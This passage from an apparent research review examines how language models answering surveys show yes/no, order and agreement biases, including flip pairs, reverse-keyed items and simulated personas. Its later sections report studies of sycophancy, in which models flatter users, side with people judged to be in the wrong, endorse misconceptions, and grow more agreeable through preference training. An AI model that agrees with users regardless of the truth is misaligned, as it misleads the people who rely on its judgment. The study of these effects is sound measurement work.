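To study this, Huang measured stance without using yes/no answers. The models rated how acceptable each of the two courses of action in a dilemma was, using 12 combinations of scale, wording and direction for each course. Huang rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one course's rating from the other's. The difference, θ, runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means the model rated both courses equally.

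The ratings also varied across equivalent versions, with θ typically changing by 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. This is small compared with a yes/no bias of 0.91, so the ratings are a reasonable benchmark. Balancing the questions seems to work even for a heavily biased model, since Sonnet 4.5's balanced yes/no stance, z, correlated with its ratings at 0.81 across the dilemmas.

Huang then fitted a curve that predicts the answers to a flipped pair from the ratings:

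p₁ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p₂ = σ((θ − m) / s).

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability and gives 0.5 at zero. The susceptibility, m, measures how far the form of the question shifts the model's effective stance. The decisiveness parameter, s, measures how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. A small s means the model switches abruptly from rejecting a course to endorsing it.

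The following values of b come from these formulas for two imaginary models, both with a susceptibility of 0.2:

| Stance (θ) | Bias when s = 0.2 | Bias when s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (undecided) | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 (strongly in favour) | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The same susceptibility can therefore produce a bias close to 1 or close to 0, depending on the question. If a test uses only questions on which a model has a firm view, the measured bias will be small, but the model may still be biased on other questions.

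The fit helps to interpret flip results near zero. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a pull towards either word should have been easy to see. Its fitted susceptibility to the words was only −0.03, which is fairly good evidence that "yes" and "no" have little pull on it, although the interval (−0.12 to +0.09) leaves room for a moderate effect. Gemini 3 Flash also had a flip result near zero, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. The fit suggests that it is pulled towards "no", but that the effect is mostly hidden because its views on most dilemmas are firm.

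Huang tested the method by predicting Claude Haiku 4.5's average biases on ten new dilemmas before reading any of its yes/no answers to them. The predictions were −0.44 for the word part and −0.37 for the position part, and the observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. Both predictions were close, but the average position part from the original dilemmas, −0.33, would have been a better prediction for position. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. The fit is therefore more useful for explaining why an average bias is small than for correcting a particular answer.

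### What extra reasoning changes

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. When Sonnet 4.5 did this, its flip result shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. The word part shrank from −0.70 to −0.15 and the position part from −0.21 to −0.07. Opus 5's flip result shrank from −0.32 to −0.04 at its maximum setting, and its strong preference for the letter B disappeared. Haiku 4.5's flip result shrank from −0.74 to −0.42, which is still a large bias.

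In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning shrank the position part from −0.13 to −0.02 but left the word part at about −0.15. Reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because Huang collected the maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks after the others, and the hosted model's behaviour had been changing. Between June and August, with reasoning off, a related measure of its order effect shrank from −0.18 to −0.09 under the same model name. Its flip result stayed at −0.27, so a researcher who tracked only that result would have missed the change.

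Reasoning did not always help. GPT-5.4-mini's flip result was +0.01 with no reasoning, +0.19 with low reasoning and +0.11 with high reasoning. Luna's flip result barely changed, but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22.

A model may also do little of the reasoning a researcher requests. Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99% of trials at its low setting. In one configuration, Sonnet 4.6 had a budget of 8,000 tokens and typically used seven tokens. Luna did no reasoning on 62% of the yes/no questions in the main comparison, even at its high setting, so its unchanged flip result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. Studies that compare reasoning settings should therefore report how many tokens the models used.

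### Evidence from other languages and from inside models

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) extended the work to six languages and eight models, four from the first study and four new ones such as GPT-6.1 sol. They collected 1.1 million replies to questions about up to 105 short moral stories. In a typical pair, one question was "Was what Finn did wrong?" and the other was whether it was right.

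Every model leaned towards "no" in every language on these plain questions. The average lean was −0.11, or −0.22 on the scale used so far, because this study halves the difference between wordings. Sonnet 5 leaned towards "no" here although its word part had been slightly positive with approve/oppose questions, so a model's lean can change direction with the kind of question, even within moral judgment. The choice of "right" and "wrong" as opposites may explain some of the lean towards "no", since an ordinary, harmless act is not wrong but may not deserve to be called right either.

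When choosing between lettered statements, the models also picked the second statement slightly more often than the first, and picked the statement that repeated the question's own term, such as "wrong", more often than the other. Swapping the order of the statements corrects only for the order bias, so a balanced test also has to swap the term in the question.

A reply to a negative question such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" could begin with either "yes" or "no" and go on to express the same judgment. Huang and colleagues had another model read whole sentences and compared its reading with a fixed rule for interpreting the opening word. The two conflicted in 31% of replies to negative questions, compared with 3% for plain ones. The full sentences still ranked the stories much as free answers did, with a typical correlation of 0.94. This is another reason to distrust one-word answers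 to "Wouldn't you agree" and "Don't you agree", since the word alone may not show which claim the model is affirming.

Research on models' internal workings also supports a distinction between a judgment and its expression. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked small open-weight models whether proposed answers to factual and mathematical questions were correct. They then made the replies harder to express, for instance by asking whether the answer was incorrect or by making "No" mean correct. For each input, they compared the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) under different instructions, removed the patterns that changed with the instructions, and tried to read the judgment from what remained.

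Jang and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The awkward instructions lowered the score of the models' final answers by an average of 0.127, but that of the internal judgment by only 0.024. The models often still had the information needed for the right answer but failed to express it. The questions in the study had right answers, so the result does not show that a model has a settled internal opinion about compulsory voting.

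Such failures could make a model look biased on a flipped pair, for example if it read "oppose" as "approve", but misreading is unlikely to be the main explanation for Sonnet 4.5's bias. This mistake would have the largest effect where the model had a firm view, and the direction of the effect would depend on that view. Sonnet 4.5's bias was largest where the model was nearly undecided, and it pointed towards "no" throughout.

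### Applying the results to surveys

Huang's main results come from asking models without personas about well-known moral dilemmas, which the models may have seen during training. Each contrast uses at most 18 dilemmas, and repeating them does not show how a model would respond to others. In a simulation, Huang's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time, so results near zero deserve some caution.

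The formulas also assume that the two questions are true opposites. Someone with no view on compulsory voting could honestly say that they neither approve of it nor oppose it, and the formulas would give that person a bias of −1. This is unlikely to explain much of Sonnet 4.5's result, because its strong negative lean followed the word "no" and mostly disappeared when numbers replaced the words. When Huang let models answer in their own words, they also chose a course in about 97.5% of replies. But many respondents in an opinion survey have no view, and a pair of yes/no questions may record their neutrality as bias.

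Personas could change the measured bias even if the model's preference for a word stayed the same. If the retired nurse's persona includes a history of voting in every election, the model has a strong reason to endorse a duty to vote under either wording. The same persona has little bearing on local zoning rules, so a preference for "no" could decide that answer. A researcher who checked for bias only on the voting question could easily miss it.

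## Agreement scales and reverse-keyed statements

Many survey questions ask respondents to rate a statement on a scale, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researcher averages the ratings of several statements into a score. A bias can distort this score without reversing any answer. If a model shifts every answer half a point towards agreement, it will seldom turn firm disagreement into agreement, but it will raise the average by half a point.

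Opposite statements expose this bias, much as flipped pairs do for yes/no questions. In a test of neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed, meaning that agreement counts towards the trait, while "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, so agreement counts against it. An anxious respondent should agree with the first and disagree with the second. One who agrees with both may be agreeing with everything. A single pair is weak evidence, since some people worry a great deal and still keep their cool, but that explanation becomes less plausible if the same thing happens across dozens of statements.

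### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe each answer with a formula:

answer = midpoint + key × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The midpoint of a five-point scale is 3. The trait is the respondent's level of neuroticism, also from 1 to 5, and the key is +1 for a forward-keyed statement and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A high trait level therefore raises answers to forward-keyed statements and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones. A positive bias raises answers to both kinds of statement, and a negative bias lowers them.

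Averaging over many statements removes most of the noise and leaves two means, one for each kind of statement. The trait and the bias then follow from their difference and their sum:

trait = midpoint + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − midpoint

Suppose a respondent's answers average 4.2 on the forward-keyed statements and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. The trait is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2, or 3.4, and the bias is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3, or 0.8. The same respondent would have scored 4.2, or rather anxious, on a test with only forward-keyed statements, and 6 − 3.4 = 2.6, or fairly calm, on one with only reverse-keyed statements.

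The table compares this respondent with three others:

| Respondent | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly anxious, leans towards agreeing | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | +0.8 |
| Slightly anxious, leans towards disagreeing | 2.6 | 1.8 | 3.4 | −0.8 |
| Anxious, no bias | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Strongly agrees with everything | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | +2.0 |

As on any balanced scale, the last respondent scores in the middle whatever their real level of anxiety. The formula is also less accurate near the ends of the scale. For example, a respondent with a trait of 4.5 and a bias of 0.8 would need to answer 5.3 on the forward-keyed statements, but the scale stops at 5, so the estimated bias is 0.65.

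The estimate measures a tendency to choose one side of the scale. That tendency could come from a preference for agreeing, for high numbers, or for one end of the list. Separating these causes requires the kind of relabelling and reordering that Huang used on yes/no questions.

An earlier measure used the same idea. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, recoded each reverse-keyed answer by subtracting it from 6, so that a high number always meant more of the trait. They then took the difference between the two means:

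agree bias = forward mean − (6 − reverse mean) = forward mean + reverse mean − 6

The agree bias is twice the bias in Meyer and colleagues' formula. The respondent with means of 4.2 and 3.4 has an agree bias of 1.6 and a bias of 0.8 under their formula.

On a 50-item personality test, the agree bias was 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and 0.6 for GPT-4, which correspond to biases of 0.75 and 0.3. The average among about a million people who had taken the test online was close to zero. GPT-4 had a stronger agree bias than 89% of them, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. All three models leaned towards agreement, but three models are not enough to conclude that language models in general do.

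### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues tested far more models and found no such general rule. They gave 56 instruction-tuned models (46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 proprietary ones) a 300-item inventory of the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. For each trait, 40 to 60% of the items are reverse-keyed. Each model answered each item in a fresh context at a temperature of zero, and the researchers compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people.

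The main test correlates the forward and reverse means across respondents. If respondents differ mostly in the trait, those with high forward means will have low reverse means, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mostly in bias, those with high forward means will also have high reverse means, and the correlation will be positive.

| Trait | Correlation across models | Correlation across people |
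|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

The correlation also gives the share of the variation that comes from bias. Let V(trait) and V(bias) be the variances of the two components across respondents. Ignoring noise, each mean has a variance of V(trait) + V(bias), and their covariance is V(bias) − V(trait). Dividing the second by the first gives the correlation r, and rearranging gives

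share due to bias = V(bias) / (V(trait) + V(bias)) = (1 + r) / 2.

For neuroticism, the share is 84% among models and 9% among people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81 to 90% among models and from 9 to 16% among people.

Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items. Including them strengthens the result, but the correlations are still between +0.55 and +0.74 without them. Many of the 56 models are different sizes from the same family, so they are not fully independent, and the exact figures are less certain than they would be with 56 unrelated respondents. However, the difference between the models and people is far too large for this to explain.

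The share describes how models differ from each other, and does not mean that 81 to 90% of any model's answer is bias. If developers had trained all their models towards much the same personality, the models would hardly differ in trait, and even small differences in bias would account for most of the variation between them. The share also leaves out any bias that all the models have in common, so if every model had a bias of +0.8, V(bias) would be zero.

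Finding the direction of the bias therefore requires the individual estimates, which fall on both sides of zero. Some models tend to agree with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements, and others tend to disagree with both. So the result is not evidence that language models in general are acquiescent. Subtracting a fixed amount from every model's answers to correct for acquiescence would make the models that tend to disagree appear to disagree even more.

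The bias is somewhat smaller in more capable models. Among the open models, it declined only slightly with model size, and the decline was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased: their typical bias was about as large as the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

Meyer and colleagues also tested attitudes to risk, using questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The riskier lottery has to be A in some problems and B in others, just as a questionnaire needs both kinds of statement. Otherwise, a model that always picks B could appear to prefer risk. The biases were larger on the risk measures than on the personality measures. A model's bias was fairly stable within one kind of questionnaire but less so between questionnaires and tasks, so an estimate from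 a personality test may not apply to a different kind of survey.

### Why a biased respondent can look reliable

Psychologists usually check whether the items in a scale go together, meaning that respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items k and the average correlation r between pairs of items:

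alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.61 have an alpha of 0.94. Researchers normally take a value that high as a sign that the items measure one stable thing.

A bias can make survey items correlate. If a group of models differ only in how readily they agree, and each answers ten forward-keyed items, the models that agree more readily will score high on all ten and the others will score low. The items will then correlate strongly even though the models do not differ in the trait.

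If five of the ten items are reverse-keyed and the answers to those five are recoded, the 20 pairs of items with the same key still correlate at +0.61, but the 25 pairs with opposite keys correlate at −0.61. The average over all 45 pairs is about −0.07, so the apparent reliability disappears.

Meyer and colleagues found nearly this pattern across 29 scales and tasks. When few or no items were reverse-keyed, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced scales and tasks, the average correlation was about zero and alpha was sometimes negative, reaching −0.52 on one task. The share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items. This relationship was much weaker in people, at −0.41, and their answers to items on balanced scales were still correlated with each other.

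The result does not seem to come from trouble with negation, which both people and models have. When the researchers removed the reverse-keyed personality items that contained a negation, the correlations between forward and reverse means changed by at most 0.08. The link between reverse-keyed items and reliability also held under all ten prompting methods they tried, including those that reversed the answer scale or kept earlier questions in the prompt.

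A model can also look consistent because the wording of the questionnaire makes it obvious which trait is being measured. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured the values and personality of eight open models both with standard questionnaires and by the probability each model gave to prepared replies to everyday requests. Earlier research had linked each reply to particular values or traits. The models gave similar scores to questionnaire items about the same trait, but their reply probabilities did not show the same consistency. When the researchers rewrote the questionnaire items to make the trait harder to recognise, the answers became less consistent.

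These two explanations concern different kinds of consistency. Alpha measures whether differences between respondents carry over from one item to the next, while Song and colleagues examined whether a single model gives similar scores to related items. Both explanations could be true, but neither implies that consistent questionnaire answers are a good guide to what a model will do elsewhere. In the same study, rankings of a model's values from two questionnaires correlated at 0.74 on average, but rankings from a questionnaire and from the reply probabilities correlated at only about 0.3.

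### Does the result apply to simulated respondents?

Meyer and colleagues treated each model as one respondent and gave it no persona, but in a simulated survey one model usually answers for hundreds of agents, each with a different persona. If the model is biased towards agreement by about the same amount each time, the average answer will be too high, but the bias will not create differences between the agents. Most of those differences should come from the personas, so there is no reason to expect bias to explain 81 to 90% of the variation between agents.

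Two linked studies provide the best evidence on how models given personas answer reverse-keyed statements. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about their work and their attitudes to change there. They gave 37 models details of 100 of the employees, such as age, education, job level and length of service, and had each model answer all 68 questions as each employee. Thirteen of the statements were reverse-keyed.

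They rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, then measured acquiescence as the average of the forward and reverse means. On a five-point scale, this index moves by 0.25 for each point of bias in the formula above. They then measured how far each model was from the human sample, in units of the index's standard deviation among people.

On average, the models leaned towards agreement by 0.24 standard deviations more than people did, a small difference, about the same as that between an average person and someone at the 59th percentile. In this survey, 29 of the 37 models leaned more towards agreement than people did. The extremes were Amazon's Nova 2 Lite at +1.26 and Claude Sonnet 5 at −0.54, so the direction still depends on the model when personas are used. People acquiesce too, so a model at zero is no more acquiescent than the employees but may still be biased.

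Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers were negatively correlated within each of the 31 models that the researchers checked. Meyer and colleagues found the opposite between models. By their formula, a negative correlation means that bias accounts for less than half of the variation, so the agents running on one model differed more in their attitudes than in their readiness to agree. The two findings are compatible because a bias shared by all of a model's agents would not affect the correlation within that model.

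That evidence comes from one workplace survey in one language. Neither study repeated the full personality test with personas, so it remains untested how much of the variation between simulated respondents on other questionnaires comes from bias.

### Misreading a reversed statement

*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a follow-up, extends the comparison to 47 ordinary language models and 14 decision models, a new type that returns a probability for each point on the scale instead of writing an answer. It also reports results for the two kinds of statement separately. In the table, zero is the human average, and the units are again standard deviations of the acquiescence index among people.

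| Model | Acquiescence index | Forward-keyed statements | Reverse-keyed statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 47 ordinary models | +0.21 | −1.20 | +1.40 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.53 | −0.66 | +1.71 |
| Clef Omni (decision model) | −0.27 | −0.96 | +0.41 |
| Solar Decide Flash (decision model) | +3.54 | +3.41 | +3.68 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 (decision model) | +2.68 | −0.85 | +6.20 |

For any single model, the index is the average of the other two columns. The typical ordinary model has an index near zero, but it agreed with forward-keyed statements much less than people did and with reverse-keyed statements much more. In the formula, its trait score is too close to the midpoint and its bias is small. One likely reason is that the models avoided strong answers. The median model chose the ends of the scale 3% of the time, while people chose them 27% of the time. The models may also have missed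 the reversal in some statements.

Solar Decide Flash is the clearest case of general agreement, since it agreed far more than people did with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements. Microsoft-Decision-1 also has a high index, but for a different reason. Its average answer to "I usually resist new ideas" was 3.86, compared with 1.86 for people. It seems to have answered many reverse-keyed statements as if they were forward-keyed. Because the employees it was simulating mostly welcomed change, the result looks like yea-saying, as it can when a person overlooks a "not". Comparing the mean for each kind of statement with the human mean helps distinguish general agreement from this kind of misreading.

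Researchers can make the same mistake in their own code. The first version of *Plausible but Not Valid* reported that GPT-5.4-mini was 1.29 scale points more acquiescent than people. The human answers to reverse-keyed statements were already recoded in the data file, but the researchers had not recoded the models' answers to match. They had also subtracted the reverse mean from the forward mean instead of averaging the two. That difference measures how well a respondent distinguishes the two kinds of statement, so someone who agrees with everything scores zero. On the corrected index, GPT-5.4-mini is 0.21 standard deviations above the human average. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė note that checking a single item with an obvious answer would have caught the recoding mismatch. GPT-5.4-mini's average on "I usually resist new ideas" was 1.97, far from the recoded human average of 4.14 but close to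 the 1.86 that people originally gave.

### Other evidence from personas and digital twins

Older models had more trouble with reversed statements. Sühr and colleagues also gave a 60-item personality test to models, using 100 short personas with lines such as "I love to hike". If the models had understood the reverse-keyed items, their answers to these should have moved in the opposite direction to their answers to the forward-keyed ones. GPT-4's answers did so only to a limited extent, and those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did not. The newer models in the Lithuanian study did better, but they also had more relevant personas, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the models themselves.

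A digital twin is a simulated respondent that a researcher builds from one real person's own answers and other details. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) had four models answer two Big Five inventories as such twins. They then compared the twins with people on each item's loading, which measures how strongly the item is tied to the others for the same trait. On the first inventory, more than half of the items had significantly different loadings in twins and people, and the ties were often stronger in the twins. On the second, fewer than half did. The items that differed most often on the second inventory included two that were reverse-keyed and two that were not, so reverse-keying explains at most part of the difference.

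These comparisons don't show whether the twins lean towards agreement. A loading depends on how answers vary together, so it would stay the same if every twin moved all its answers up by half a point. Estimating this bias would require the average raw answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

Simulated respondents with personas often look more reliable than people. In the Lithuanian study, alpha was higher than the human value in 79% of model-subscale combinations, typically by about 0.05. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute this mainly to the narrow range of the models' answers. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), alpha on a scale of intuitive thinking was 0.87 for the twins and 0.75 for people, but on a scale of quantitative thinking the values were nearly equal, at 0.78 for the twins and 0.79 for people. The twins' scores varied less than people's on both scales.

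A shared lean towards agreement cannot explain the higher values, because alpha depends only on how respondents differ. Alpha also stays high when some items are reverse-keyed. On the scale of attitudes to change, 5 of the 18 statements were reverse-keyed, and alpha was within 0.08 of the human value of 0.92 in all 37 models. More likely, the model bases every answer on one general impression of the persona, such as a keen manager or a weary clerk. People's answers are less uniform, because an employee may enjoy new projects and still dread the next reorganisation.

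## Where the lean towards agreement comes from

A lean towards agreement could come from how developers trained the model, from leading wording, or from how common the word "yes" is in the training text. Most of the relevant experiments study sycophancy, where a chatbot that gives advice agrees with the user's own opinion. Their results help explain acquiescence only if the two have a common cause. A full explanation would also have to cover why some models lean towards "no".

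### Training on human approval

If people prefer replies that agree with them, preference training should teach a model to agree. If this explanation is right, people's choices should favour agreement, models should agree more after the training than before it, and most models trained this way should lean towards yes.

The first prediction has some support. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, by 23 features, then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that people preferred a reply. No feature changed it by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

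They also used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, chosen because readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by construction. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher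 in quality and were more willing to use the model again. Developers who train on such ratings, or who want users to return, therefore have an incentive to make models agree.

A model can side with the user and still lean towards "no", for example by telling a poster "No, you weren't wrong". Cheung and colleagues found that their models leaned towards "no" on dilemmas taken from the same kind of Reddit post.

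More recent evidence suggests that people's preference for agreement is weaker than these results imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how agreeable the replies were in three preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points, and the two tied in the rest. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on replies, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

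The gap was often largest where the user was right, so people were partly rewarding correct answers. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model a general link between agreement and reward. Such a link is the most plausible way for preference training to cause acquiescence, because it would not depend on what the user claimed.

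A small preference can still have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard description of preference training, in which the probability of each reply is multiplied by e^(βr) and then rescaled. Here r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training. If every agreeing reply earns Δ more reward than every disagreeing one, this becomes

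odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(βΔ).

Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 59% of the HH-RLHF comparisons. If agreement were the only difference between replies, a standard reward model would set Δ to ln(0.59/0.41), or 0.36. A model that agreed half the time before training would then agree 59% of the time at β = 1 and 86% of the time at β = 5. Training strengthens whichever preference the data contain, so if people had preferred the agreeable reply in only 41% of comparisons, agreement would fall to 14% at β = 5.

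Real reward models score agreement higher on some prompts and correction higher on others. Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Sharma and colleagues found that selecting replies with Claude 2's reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 increased some kinds.

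The second prediction, that models agree more after the training, can be tested on models whose developers publish a version from each stage. Parikh did this with four open models. The table shows how many percentage points agreement rose when the user first wrote "I've settled on Luna", compared with the neutral question:

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final version |
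|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | +19 | +19 | +42 | +36 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −1 | +13 | +18 | +18 |
| Tulu 3 8B | +2 | +20 | +24 | +24 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | +17 | – | – | +31 |

The final versions of all four models agreed with the user more than the base versions did, but preference training accounts for only part of the rise. It raised agreement a lot in the biggest OLMo model. In the two smaller models with published intermediate stages, most of the increase came with instruction tuning, before preference training began. Two of the base models already agreed more when the user had stated a choice. Sharma and colleagues likewise found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began.

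These figures measure how models respond to a user's opinion. Evidence from plain yes/no questions supports the approval explanation less, since instruction tuning reduced the bias in the models that Bhatt and Ivanova tested. Tjuatja and colleagues also reported that Llama 2 chat models, which had been through preference training, reacted less to acquiescence wording than their base versions, except in the largest pair.

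The third prediction fails. Approval training alone should push all models in the same direction, but some agree with both a statement and its opposite, while others reject both. According to 404 Media, Cheung and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have introduced the lean towards "no". If fine-tuning explains both leans equally well, it doesn't predict which one a model will have.

Approval training could still be one cause among several, because developers don't all reward the same things. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with automated judges whose scoring rules either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Emphasising these values, which they had picked because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points. Values picked at random sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered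 it. Two developers with different scoring rules could therefore produce models that lean in opposite directions.

Some of the difference between models may also predate this training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) designed an experiment to separate the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning and chance on models' cognitive biases. They concluded that the biases originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning modifies them.

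### Leading wording and the user's opinion

If leading wording causes the lean, a model should agree more when the prompt suggests an answer and show no lean when it doesn't. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested how the form of a message affects sycophancy. The researchers wrote 40 debatable yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into ten messages that were not questions. The messages varied in how certain the user sounded, whether they said "I" or "the user", and whether they affirmed or denied the claim.

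GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times, in 150 to 200 words. Two models then graded every reply for sycophancy from 0 to 15. The table shows the estimated effect of each form, where zero is the average over all forms:

| Form of the message | Example | Effect on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" | −2.93 |
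| Statement | "Couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" | −0.14 |
| Belief | The same claim after "I believe that" | +0.72 |
| Conviction | The same claim after "I am convinced that" | +0.82 |

The effects are on a log-odds scale, so a difference of d between two forms multiplies the odds of a higher score by e^d. Turning a question into a plain statement multiplies the odds by about 16. Adding "I believe" or "the user believes" to the statement multiplies them by a further 2.4, while replacing belief with conviction multiplies them by only 1.1. Using the first person instead of "the user" also has a small effect, multiplying the odds by about 1.2 (the estimates were 0.88 and 0.66).

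Dubois and colleagues also put the gap between questions and all other messages at 24 percentage points on the grading scale. That would be 3.6 of the 15 points, which is hard to reconcile with a median score of 1 across all replies. The order of the forms is therefore more certain than the size of the gaps between them.

Dubois and colleagues therefore tested turning the user's message into a question before answering it, and compared this with an instruction to respond "without being sycophantic". By the same calculation, the instruction cut the odds of a higher score by 46%. Having the model rephrase the message before answering cut them by 62%, and having a separate model rephrase it first cut them by 81%. Changing "I" to "the user" cut them by about 21%, less than the plain instruction did in the same comparison.

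Telling a model not to be sycophantic can also make it more so. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) told six models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence their answers to debate questions. Sycophancy fell in some models and rose in others, and the instruction helped least when the user sounded most certain.

The rephrasing result is of limited use for surveys. A neutral question contains no opinion for the model to agree with, so a low sycophancy score is partly a result of how sycophancy is measured. The model could still answer "yes" to both a question and its opposite. The study also graded long replies to a user, whereas survey respondents choose one option. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of *Ask Don't Tell* adds that the prompts were artificial, covered a single turn of conversation and had no factually correct answers.

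Still, the plain statements in this experiment resemble the items on an agree/disagree scale, since neither contains "I believe". If a model treats any statement in the prompt as the user's opinion, a questionnaire could trigger sycophancy even if the researcher didn't mean to express a view. Researchers could test this by attributing the same item to the interviewer, to a critic of the interviewer, or to nobody.

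Tag questions, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?", show that leading wording does not always produce agreement. The first version of Parikh's study covered 45 models, and its companion paper, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), reports that the effect of adding "right?" ranged from +32 to −32 percentage points relative to the neutral question. In the later version, with 106 models, the effect ranged from +32 for MythoMax, an older open model, to −42 for Claude Opus 4.6, and averaged −7.

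The effect fell from +4 in GPT-3.5-Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1-Sol, and from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. DeepSeek was the only one of the six families Parikh tracked in which the effect never fell below zero. Many of the older models' effects are too small to distinguish from zero, so the evidence that newer models answer against the tag is stronger than the evidence that older ones answered in line with it.

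Part of the older models' agreement also came from a preference for the word "yes". When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, the effect fell from +32 to +4 in MythoMax and from +16 to 0 in Qwen-2.5-72B. The newer models' resistance remained, and 48 of the 49 models with a clearly negative effect still had one.

The models that resisted the tag seem to have reacted to the tag itself rather than to the user's wish for agreement. "Correct?" had a similar effect to "right?", with a correlation of 0.89 across models, but the resistant models still agreed at least as often when the user announced a choice without a tag. They also agreed more when the tag was "maybe?". Across all 106 models, agreement was on average 27 points higher with "maybe?" than with "right?". Some of that gap arises because it is easier to accept that Luna might be better than that she is.

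This result differs from *Ask Don't Tell*, where agreement rose with the user's certainty, and from Bhalla and Gligorić, who also generally found more agreement with more certain users. One possible explanation is that developers have trained recent models to be wary when a user asks them to confirm a view, which "right?" does and "I am convinced" does not. None of the four open models in the table above resisted the tag at any stage, which would fit a training step that only some developers use, though Parikh cannot say what that step is.

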